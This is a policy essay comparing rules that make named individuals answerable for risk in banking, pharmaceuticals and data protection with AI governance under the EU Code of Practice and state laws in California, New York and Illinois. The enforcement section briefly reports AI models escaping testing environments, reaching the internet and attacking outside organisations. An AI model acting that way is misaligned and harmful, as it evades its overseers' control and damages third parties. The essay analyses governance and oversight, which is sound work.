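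Between the start of 2016 and late 2020, the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals, mostly over older standards. The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. Penalties are therefore a real but fairly remote prospect, and they can take years to arrive, as Abarca's did when it came five years after the migration.

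### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the British government proposed loosening the regime. The government and both regulators now aim to halve its burden. Most of the saving comes from changing the certification rules, which require firms to vet less senior staff every year. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports complaints that the certificate had become a formality. In October 2026 the regulators proposed ending certification for about 139,000 people, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Senior managers would keep the duty of responsibility.

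Two changes have already affected senior managers. Since April 2026, firms have had up to six months to report changes to their statements and maps (HFW, *Key update on SM&CR reforms*, 2026), so a regulator's copy of the map can be months out of date. A firm with an unexpected vacancy must also apply for approval of a replacement within 12 weeks, and the candidate can do the job in the meantime. The American rules that applied to Silicon Valley Bank set no such deadline.

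A larger change would let firms fill some senior posts by notifying the regulators instead of seeking their approval. This matters for internal disputes because outside approval limits a chief executive's freedom to pick a monitor who will defer to them. A minority of respondents to HM Treasury worried that internal pressure, for instance from a parent company, would lead to unsuitable appointments. Lawyers have warned that the reforms could let in "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*.

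It is unclear how much protection approval gives. By 2020 the PRA had never formally rejected a candidate, but in one year firms made 1,360 applications and withdrew 98. Some firms presumably withdrew because they expected a rejection. The legislation for these changes, the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), was still before the House of Commons in late November.

### The Qualified Person

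European drug law gives an individual both a personal duty and a veto over each batch of a drug. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person permanently at its disposal. This person must have a degree in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or a related science and, normally, at least two years' practical experience in drug manufacturing. The Qualified Person must certify in a register that each batch complies with the law and with the drug's marketing authorisation. The register must remain available to inspectors for at least five years.

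An American quality unit can also reject a batch, but the firm decides who acts for the unit. In Europe, a plant manager who wants to ship a batch has to persuade a specialist, the Qualified Person, to certify it by name. This difference doesn't affect the failed eye drops, because nobody can approve them under either system. It matters more when a batch meets its specification but something unexpected happened on the filling line. The European manufacturing rules let the Qualified Person certify such a batch after a thorough assessment of the deviation, so the decision depends on that person's judgement.

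The sanctions also fall on the individual. Member states must enforce the Qualified Person's duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and they may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. Because Qualified Persons could lose their profession, they have a good reason to refuse an employer. But the directive does not protect them from dismissal, and a firm with several could in principle take a difficult batch to the one most likely to approve it. As with American quality units, no comparison group exists to show whether the role makes medicines safer.

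### The data protection officer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does nearly the opposite, giving a named person strong protection but no veto. Since 2018, it has required a data protection officer at public bodies and at companies whose core business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data. The officer advises on the law, monitors compliance and deals with the regulator.

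Article 38 forbids the organisation to instruct the officer on how to do these tasks, or to dismiss or penalise the officer for doing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and must receive the necessary resources and access to data. The officer may have other duties if they create no conflict of interest. But the organisation decides what to do with the data and pays the fine if it breaks the law. Official guidelines confirm that the officer is not personally liable for the organisation's breaches, and recommend that the organisation record its reasons when it rejects the officer's advice.

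The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, clarified the limits of this protection in *X-FAB Dresden* (February 2023). The officer in that case also chaired his company's works council, which represents employees. The company removed him as data protection officer at the regional regulator's request, and he sued. German law allows such a removal only for just cause, a stricter rule than the GDPR's. The court accepted this rule, provided that it did not keep an unsuitable or conflicted officer in place. It also held that a conflict may exist if the officer's other work involves deciding the purposes and methods of data processing. Germany's Federal Labour Court later ruled that the two roles were incompatible and upheld the removal.

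The court's test for conflicts of interest would be easy to apply to an AI company. A safety officer who also decides which models to train, and how, would be monitoring her own decisions. The ruling also shows that protecting an officer from dismissal may make it hard for a company to replace one who is merely bad at the job.

In 2023, 25 data protection authorities surveyed data protection officers and organisations and received more than 17,000 replies. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, published the results in January 2024. Most officers said that they had the skills they needed and that nobody instructed them how to do their work. The authorities also found that some officers had too few resources, conflicting roles or no regular access to top management. The officers' answers suggest that the ban on instructions is widely observed, though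 some officers may receive no instructions because they have stopped objecting. The answers are weaker evidence that officers have influence, because a manager can comply fully with Article 38 of the GDPR and still ignore an officer's advice.

### The McDonald's ruling

American law has no general equivalent of the Senior Managers Regime, but Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, has moved a little in that direction. Its courts had long held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company and respond to warning signs. In January 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that officers owe this duty too.

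The defendant, David Fairhurst, was the former head of human resources at McDonald's. Shareholders accused him of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court said an officer's duty normally covers their own area. However, a chief executive or chief compliance officer may have to watch the whole company, and any officer might have to report an especially serious danger outside their area. Liability requires bad faith, such as consciously ignoring a warning, so an honest mistake like misjudging a safety test would not be enough.

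At a Delaware AI company, the heads of safety and product would presumably each have to act on serious warnings about a model within their own area or report them upward. Neither would gain any power to decide whether the model is released. The threat of a lawsuit is also limited, because shareholders who sue on the company's behalf usually have to show that the board can't be trusted to decide whether to sue. In March 2023 the court dismissed the McDonald's case after rejecting the claims against the directors, so Fairhurst never faced a trial on the oversight claim.

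### Does personal liability help?

The best-supported argument for these laws is that they clarify who is responsible for what. Some firms told the PRA that the regime had improved handovers between senior staff and clarified what the board was responsible for. These benefits are mundane, but they matter because disputes over who decides are partly about facts that a good map of responsibilities would record.

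Supporters also argue that liability helps people resist pressure. In a poll of nearly 200 finance executives a year after the regime began, 55 percent saw a positive effect and 15 percent a negative one. *Increased Personal Liability has been good for the UK Financial Services*, published by FF News, quotes a director of Duff & Phelps, the consultancy behind the poll, who said that the threat of sanctions made compliance staff put their duties first. This is weak evidence because the consultancy advises firms on regulation. The argument is still plausible, and liability should help most when someone can refuse to sign, as the Qualified Person can, because a liable officer without a veto can only object and keep a record of the objection.

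Critics say that such laws produce scapegoats. The PRA fined Abarca for his own failure to check, and he had the authority to act, having been instrumental in postponing TSB's migration in 2017. It may still seem harsh that one executive paid personally when the board oversaw the migration and Sabadell had drawn up the original timetable. The scapegoating objection would be much stronger against a law that punished a head of safety for a release she had opposed and could not stop. The reasonable steps test gives her a defence, though she might spend years arguing it.

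Defensive paperwork is a more serious concern, because the regulator has to judge from records whether a manager took reasonable steps. TSB's suppliers gave assurances to SABIS, which gave one to Abarca, who gave one to the board. Each document made the next easier to sign, and together they made the bank look more ready than it was. The PRA penalised Abarca for relying on this chain. The penalty should discourage managers from accepting assurances they have not tested, but it could instead lead them to ask for longer written assurances.

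Most firms told the PRA that the regime had not stopped them recruiting the people they needed. Some had trouble hiring from outside finance, particularly in information technology and digital services. This was partly because those skills were in high demand, but also because people from other industries were less used to personal regulatory duties. AI companies would recruit from much the same pool.

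## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms specific to such models. Article 55 places this duty on the company without naming a committee or officer. Recital 114, which is explanatory and non-binding, mentions accountability and governance processes only as examples of what a developer might put in place. The voluntary Code of Practice details who inside the company should do what.

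### A voluntary route to compliance

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, chose independent experts to write the Code, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern all providers of these models, while the Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few whose models carry systemic risk. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, where member states are represented, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Companies that sign can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't sign have to show compliance by other means.

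*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a signatory can still be found in breach. Presumably, a signatory that breaks a commitment has not automatically broken the Act either. It could try to show that it met Article 55 in some other way, though it would start from a weak position.

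Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It complained that other parts of the Act and the Code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Safety and Security chapter contains all the Code's rules on internal responsibility, so xAI is as committed to those rules as the full signatories are.

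Meta declined to sign the code. It has the same duties under Article 55 as the signatories but has made no promise about which of its executives will carry them out. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, which gives companies a fairly strong reason to sign the voluntary code.

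### Four responsibilities and a presumption

Commitment 8 covers the allocation of responsibility for systemic risk. Under Measure 8.1, a signatory must clearly define who is responsible for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance. It must spread these responsibilities across the board, executives, operational teams and any internal or external auditors, in a way that suits its structure.

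Every signatory must meet this requirement, which leaves much unspecified. The measure then describes one arrangement, and a company that adopts all of it, as appropriate for its models' risks, is presumed to have complied.

| Responsibility | Who holds it under the presumption | Easier version for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body | Mainly one board member |
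| Ownership | Executives who also run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or head of product | None |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer | At least one executive |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit function behind them | Periodic review by the board |

A company can choose a different arrangement and still comply, but it must be ready to explain why its arrangement is clear and suitable. The drafters seem to have wanted both precision and flexibility, and a presumption is a reasonable way to get some of each. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that developers should have a clear idea of how to meet each measure, and that the Code should also recognise less burdensome approaches that are at least as safe.

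The arrangement closely follows the three lines model, so here too the heads of research and product own the risk, and safety staff monitor how they manage it. Owners must also pass responsibility down to the managers below them. The person who runs the coding product, for example, would own part of the risk from that product.

The monitor has two advantages. She must belong to the company's executive management, which rules out a junior safety lead who reports to the head of research. Except at smaller companies, she also can't be responsible for research or product development.

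Measure 8.1 does not give the person who monitors risk a reporting line to the board, whereas the Federal Reserve's rules give one to a bank's chief risk officer. In the Code, only the person responsible for assurance has an explicit duty to report to the board or another independent body. The measure also lacks the protection against instructions and dismissal that European law gives a data protection officer. A chief executive can therefore replace a monitor who raises objections with a more agreeable one, and the company keeps its presumption of compliance.

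The Code also leaves unclear who controls the safety tests. It defines ownership as managing the risks, "including the systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes and measures", but the presumption assigns "conducting risk assessments" to the monitor. In the dispute over releasing an AI model, the research staff think the tests measure the wrong thing. The head of research could argue that choosing the assessment process is part of owning the risk, and the head of safety could answer that conducting assessments is her job. Both have a decent argument from the text. The company can resolve this in its own procedures.

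Measure 8.1 does not prevent a company from giving the monitor more power than this. The company could require her signature on every release and probably keep the presumption, since the heads of research and product would still be managing the risk day to day.

### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1. The resources must include staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power.

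The measure's use of "everyone" is a problem for the safety staff because it includes the heads of research and product. A safety team gets a claim to computing power for its evaluations, but no guaranteed minimum and no priority over the teams that want the same machines to train the next model. What counts as "appropriate" depends on the risk, which the people competing for the machines are likely to disagree about.

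A reporting duty elsewhere in the Code makes this claim somewhat stronger. When a company reports on a new model to the AI Office, it must describe the access and resources its internal evaluation teams had. A head of safety who was given two days and a handful of processors for a major evaluation could point out that the company will have to report this to the regulator.

Measure 8.3 commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture and to making sure that people responsible for systemic risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. It lists seven example indicators of such a culture, including that staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk, that their incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking, that anonymous surveys show they are comfortable raising concerns, and that internal reports lead to action.

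The Code's examples would be useful signs of whether safety staff have influence. A survey in which most evaluators said they were afraid to object would be better evidence than an organisation chart. But because these are only examples, a company doesn't have to run the survey, and if it does, the Code doesn't require it to publish the answers.

The last indicator is that the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad performance reviews and hostile treatment at work. This would protect a head of safety who went to the regulator, but one who objected only inside the company would have to rely on the vaguer indicators about challenge and independence.

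### Who approves a release

Commitment 4 sets the chapter's strictest rule on release. A signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon will not be, the signatory must first reduce them to an acceptable level. That can mean withholding or recalling the model, adding safeguards and assessing the risks again.

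The Code prohibits a company from launching a model that the company has found too dangerous. But none of the Code's measures names the executive or committee that must approve a release, so it is unclear whose finding counts as the company's.

Only a developer's own documents show who decides there. Commitment 1 requires each signatory to write a Safety and Security Framework, the equivalent of what other laws call a frontier AI framework. This must describe how the company will judge whether risks are acceptable, what safeguards it would need at each level of danger, and how it has divided responsibility for assessing and reducing risk. The company must have "confirmed" the Framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. The Code's glossary defines a confirmed document as one that has received the approvals the company's governance procedures require. The chief executive's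 signature is enough if those procedures require no other. If they also require the head of safety's, the company has given her a veto over the Framework.

Suppose the company in the release dispute has defined three tiers of hacking ability. A tier 1 model can exploit flaws that are already public. A tier 2 model can break into a small, weakly defended network without human help, and a tier 3 model can do the same to a well-defended one. The Framework allows release at tier 2 with certain safeguards and forbids it at tier 3. The new model has reached tier 2, and the safety staff are halfway through the tier 3 tests.

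The head of product wants to launch because the model has not passed a tier 3 test so far. The head of safety can cite several of the Code's requirements in response. The company must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, and its evaluations must be at least state of the art. It must also apply a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the assessment, including the possibility that testers missed some of the model's capabilities. A model that has come close to tier 3 in half the tests might well count as tier 3 once the company adds the margin.

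The margin also makes the research staff's complaint less useful to the head of product. If the tests are a poor guide to real hacking ability, the result is less certain and the company should leave a wider margin.

But the company wrote the tiers and also chooses the size of the margin, which need only be "appropriate". The chief executive could decide that the completed tests are sufficient and the risk acceptable, even if the head of safety objects, without breaking any rule about who decides. The AI Office might later conclude that the assessment was inadequate, but it would be objecting to the substance of the decision rather than to who made it.

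The head of safety may still have more influence than this suggests. If her team conducts the assessments, the company can't honestly finish the required assessment without its work, and finding other people to do it takes time. But this gives her control over the work, not a right to decide, so a chief executive who is determined to launch can give the remaining tests to someone else, though it would be embarrassing to give them to the research staff.

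The chief executive could also change the tiers. This would remove the problem only on paper, as Silicon Valley Bank did when it changed the modelling assumptions behind its measure of interest-rate risk. A drug maker's quality unit can refuse a looser specification, but the Code gives the monitoring executive no such control over the tiers. It does require the company to record how and why it changed its Framework, which would at least be hard to do if the real reason was that the model had failed. The company must also give the AI Office the full updated text within five business days of confirming the update, but the two-week rule appears to apply only to the original Framework. A company could therefore apparently loosen a tier and launch the model the next day, before the AI Office learned of the change.

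### What the regulator learns about the decision

Commitment 7 requires the company to give the AI Office a Model Report. The report must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would stop being true. It must also describe how the company decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision.

The company normally sends the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, but the office does not have to approve it before the launch. The full version can arrive up to 15 business days later if the office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay with its reasons for proceeding.

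The requirement to describe the decision is probably the most useful provision in the chapter for a monitor without a veto. Its weakness is that the company writes the description, and the Code does not expressly require it to mention that the head of safety objected. The company could truthfully write "The executive team decided after reviewing all evaluation results" even if she had argued against the decision and lost.

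Reports by outside evaluators are better protected than a dissenting memo from the company's own monitor. The company must attach any available evaluator reports, subject to confidentiality, and the evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings. The Code has no matching provision for the monitor's memo. However, signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and be able to show them to the AI Office on request, so an investigator could ask for the memo if the monitor wrote one.

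### What changed from the third draft

The third draft, of March 2025, had 16 commitments for developers of models with systemic risk, while the final chapter has ten. Commitment 8 is almost unchanged from its predecessor in the draft, which already required clear responsibilities at all levels, appropriate resources and a healthy risk culture.

Commitment 4 is firmer in the final text than in the draft. Under the draft, a developer would compare a model's risks with its acceptance criteria and use the comparison "to inform the decision" about whether to proceed. That wording would have let a chief executive launch a model despite a bad result. The final text requires the company to base the decision on whether the risks are acceptable, and to proceed only if they are. The change in substance may be smaller than the change in wording, however, because the draft left the details to separate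 measures.

The final Code, by contrast, weakened its own promise to protect whistleblowers. The draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against any worker who reported systemic risks to the authorities. The final version describes retaliation more fully but lists not retaliating as just one example of a healthy risk culture. Staff in the EU can still rely on the Union's whistleblower directive, which the Code explicitly leaves unaffected (Samwald et al.).

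By March 2025, the drafters had also dropped key performance indicators and put more weight on reporting. This probably weakened Commitment 8, since an indicator could have tracked how often the monitoring executive objected to a release and what happened next.

Reactions to the draft were often too general to show what people thought of the governance measures. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that provisions which were overly complex or went beyond the Act would use up limited risk-management resources without clear benefit. The director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, supported the Code as a crucial way of spelling out developers' obligations and compared it to safety standards for car engines. xAI's choice is perhaps more revealing. It could have rejected parts of the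 Code, but it accepted the chapter that contains Commitment 8, which suggests that it did not find the commitment very threatening.

The Future Society and two other civil society organisations have since written an open letter to EU leaders, with support from researchers including Stuart Russell (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They argue that the most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves, such as their computing power and evaluation results, and that the EU needs the capacity to check these claims. The criticism applies directly to internal governance, since a claim about who really made a decision would be harder to check than either of these.

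### Enforcement since August 2026

Companies had duties under the Act for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million under the 3 percent limit. The rules do not fine the executive who approved a bad release, because the penalty applies only to the company.

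The AI Office's evaluation unit started with 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is a small team to judge the quality of the leading developers' risk assessments, let alone examine how each company reached its decisions.

On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The office has also opened a whistleblower channel. This may help safety staff more than much of Commitment 8 does, because it gives them someone outside the company to tell when they lose an internal argument.

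Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were the first test of the new powers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. By late November the Commission had also asked both companies how they had changed their risk assessment and safety practices since the incidents.

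The topics that officials have described publicly do not include the division of responsibility inside the companies, but the questions about Article 55 could easily extend to it, and the incidents would be a good occasion to ask. Under the presumption in Measure 8.1, the head of research owns the risk from developing a model, while the monitoring executive conducts risk assessments. If a model escapes during a safety test, the monitor's work may have caused the harm. The Code keeps the monitor away from research and product development because those activities create risk, but it has no similar rule for testing, which can evidently create risk too.

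The Commission may not be able to act on the incidents, because the Act exempts research activities and lawyers have questioned whether it covers models that were still in testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could nonetheless count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. Signatories have promised to stop development as well as sales if a model's risks are unacceptable. But if the research exemption is broad, a head of safety who objects before launch will have little legal support beyond that promise.

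Stanciuc (2026) reported on December 6 in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

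## State AI laws and attorney general agreements in the United States

State legislatures have twice passed bills that would have required frontier AI developers to put senior staff in charge of following their safety rules. California's governor vetoed one in 2024. New York's governor signed the other in December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to rewrite it, and the requirement had been removed by the end of March 2026. The remaining state laws let each developer decide who inside the company is responsible for safety, then hold the developer to its own description of that arrangement. The conditions that Delaware and California attached to OpenAI's 2025 restructuring go further by giving a particular committee the power to stop a release, but they bind only OpenAI.

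### One clause in five texts

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would mainly have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and make sure staff followed it, "including by designating senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". These personnel would also have monitored and reported on the protocol's implementation.

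On its own, this mandate was weak. The developer would have chosen the senior staff and could have chosen its head of research. The clause gave them no power to stop a release and did not specify who would receive their reports. But other provisions supported it. From 2026, an outside auditor would have assessed the company's internal controls every year, including its "designation and empowerment" of these senior staff. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have had to sign a statement of compliance for the state's attorney general and describe the materials and tests behind it. The first statement would have been due within 30 days of a model's release. In the release dispute, the head of safety could have reminded the chief technology officer that a senior executive would soon have to vouch in writing for tests her team had not finished.

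The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes a passage from Governor Gavin Newsom's veto message. In it, he agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols but would not accept a solution that lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He objected there to the evidence behind the whole bill, not to any of the points above.

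California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a frontier AI framework (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA database of AI laws, 2025). The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, the ninth of which is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". A company must therefore have some governance practices, but the law doesn't specify any, and it has no clause on senior personnel.

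The enacted text also omits two provisions that would have revealed more about internal decisions. The version before the Assembly committee in July 2025 required a developer that released a model posing a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons and how it made the decision. The committee also wanted annual outside audits from 2030.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, started closer to SB 1047. According to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a developer needed a safety and security protocol before it could release a model, and the protocol had to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". Because this clause was part of the definition of a protocol, a document that designated nobody would not have qualified, and the developer could not lawfully have released its model. The clause was already in the New York State Senate's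 original print of the bill. The act also banned any release that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The amendment, S 8828, repeals all of this and substitutes a new article. As lawyers' summaries suggest, the new article in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not mention senior personnel. All that remains of the old clause is California's line about internal governance practices. The law requires each large developer to name a first, second and third point of contact for official inquiries, but not to tell the state who can stop a release.

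The original act was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, about a week before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. The senior personnel clause may therefore have been formally in force for a few days. The new article applies from January 1, 2027.

| Text | What it requires on internal roles | Outside check on those roles | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Designate senior staff responsible for compliance | Annual audit from 2026 | Vetoed in 2024 |
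| SB 53 (California) | Describe internal governance practices | None | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act as signed (New York) | Designate senior staff responsible for compliance | None | Replaced in March 2026 |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Describe internal governance practices in detail | None | Applies from January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Describe internal governance practices | Annual audit from 2028 | Enacted in 2026 |

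### Why New York dropped it

Hochul's stated reason, in the message accompanying her signature, was that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) also quotes her promise in the message that developers would publish frameworks "with standardized criteria".

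This reason fits some of what New York removed, such as the ban on releases that create an "unreasonable risk". It doesn't fit the senior personnel clause very well, because "designate senior personnel" is more specific than "internal governance practices" and a regulator could quickly check compliance with it.

The senior personnel clause more likely disappeared because California's SB 53 didn't have it, and perhaps nobody thought it worth fighting for. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that the governor's draft replaced the whole act with text almost identical to SB 53. The legislators then bargained over changes to that text. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists what they won, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents and a new oversight office. It also lists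 their main losses, the ban on unsafe releases and a threshold based on computing cost. Neither list includes the senior personnel clause.

### How a company's own description becomes binding

Under California's law, the developer decides how to divide responsibility for safety and publishes the arrangement in its framework. It must then comply with the framework, and it must not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. New York's law copies these steps. In both states, the attorney general can sue over a breach of either duty. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

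The effect on the head of safety depends on how her own company words its framework. Suppose the framework requires her written approval before any model is released. If the chief executive launches a model over her objection, the company has broken the law, and if it then reports that it followed its framework, it has probably committed a second violation. If the framework instead lets the chief executive decide after consulting her, the same launch is lawful, provided he consulted her. A framework that mentions only "a cross-functional review" leaves it unclear whether anyone could have refused the release.

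A state can thus give a voluntary veto something close to legal force, which the three lines model and the Federal Reserve's rules do not do. But the same rule gives companies a reason not to offer a veto, because a developer that promises its head of safety the final decision takes on a legal risk that a developer with a vaguer framework avoids.

New York's law gives developers slightly less room to be vague. It requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's law requires only a description of how the developer approaches it. One subject is how the developer reviews its risk assessments as part of the decision to release a model. The attorney general could argue that a description of this decision is not detailed if it omits who makes it. No court has ruled on this because the law is not yet in force.

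A chief executive can also change an inconvenient framework. Both laws require the company to publish a material change and a justification within 30 days of making it. The justification would be awkward to write and could not be materially false, but the company could apparently remove the requirement for the head of safety's approval on Monday, launch on Tuesday and publish the change and its justification four weeks later.

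The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer just above the $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in about $42 million a month. If a new model would add 3 percent to that revenue, delaying it by a month would cost more than a $1 million penalty. Bad publicity and the risk of later lawsuits probably matter more to the company than the fine.

A developer must publish the transparency report only when it "deploys" a model, and giving the model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. A company that offers a hundred customers an "evaluation preview" may therefore be able to put the model into use before it has to publish a summary of the risk assessment. However, its framework must also cover extensive use inside the company.

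### What an overruled safety team can do

California's protection for employees is probably worth more to a safety team than the framework rules. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting certain dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them or a colleague who can investigate, so the law protects an objection even if it is made only inside the company. The European Code of Practice is much vaguer about this.

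The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A head of safety whose tests are unfinished may struggle to meet the second condition, because she doesn't yet know whether the model is dangerous. The first may be easier to meet, but that again depends on what the company wrote in its framework. If the framework promises that the company will finish those tests before release, launching without them violates the law, and she can object on that ground.

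If an employee is dismissed after making a protected objection and sues, she need only show that the objection probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can ask the court to intervene while the case is pending, and if she wins, the court can order the company to pay her lawyers' fees.

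Large developers must also run a channel through which these employees can report dangers anonymously. The person who reports gets a monthly update, and the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses. This gives safety staff a route to the board that the chief executive can't lawfully block, somewhat like the chief risk officer's reporting line at a large American bank. But quarterly sharing can be too slow to affect a release. If an evaluator objects in the second week of January, the directors might not read about it until late March, when the model has been on sale for two months.

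New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so staff there must rely on general employment law. California's SB 53 already contains monthly updates and quarterly summaries, although the firm presents Illinois's anonymous channel, which includes both, as an advance on California.

None of these provisions lets the safety team stop a release. They protect people who object and provide for their objections to reach senior management, but the chief executive can still launch the model unless the framework gives someone else the decision. A state attorney general can punish a company for breaching its framework, but cannot use these laws to punish it for a bad decision that followed its own procedure.

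### What New York's regulator could add

New York's new oversight office is part of its Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office may adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the act and consider further reporting and publication requirements. California's supervising agency has no such broad power. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects the department may try to lead on AI as it has on cybersecurity.

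Supporters of named safety officers can point to an encouraging precedent in New York. The state's Department of Financial Services requires most of the firms it supervises to designate a chief information security officer under its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, which has been in force since 2017. The officer oversees the security programme and reports to the board in writing at least once a year. Since 2024, the officer and the firm's most senior executive have both had to sign the firm's annual compliance filing.

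Part 500 gives the security officer a small decision right. Firms must generally use multi-factor authentication for logins, and can substitute another safeguard only if the security officer approves it in writing as at least equally secure. A similar rule for AI would suit the release dispute fairly well. The research staff, who believe the required tests measure the wrong thing, could replace them with better ones if they first persuaded the head of safety. She would not need a veto over the launch itself, which would be much more to ask of a regulator.

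It is doubtful that the office could adopt a rule requiring a company to have a head of safety. The office may make rules only to implement the act, and a developer challenging the rule in court would first point out that the legislature repealed a version that demanded senior personnel. The office could surely specify what a description of governance practices must contain, such as who approves a release, whom the head of safety reports to and whether anyone has overruled her in the past year.

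### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, revives part of SB 1047's clause on senior personnel in its audit requirement. From 2028, large developers must publish a framework that includes the usual provision on internal governance practices. Each must also hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including "its designation and empowerment of senior personnel", which matches SB 1047 almost word for word.

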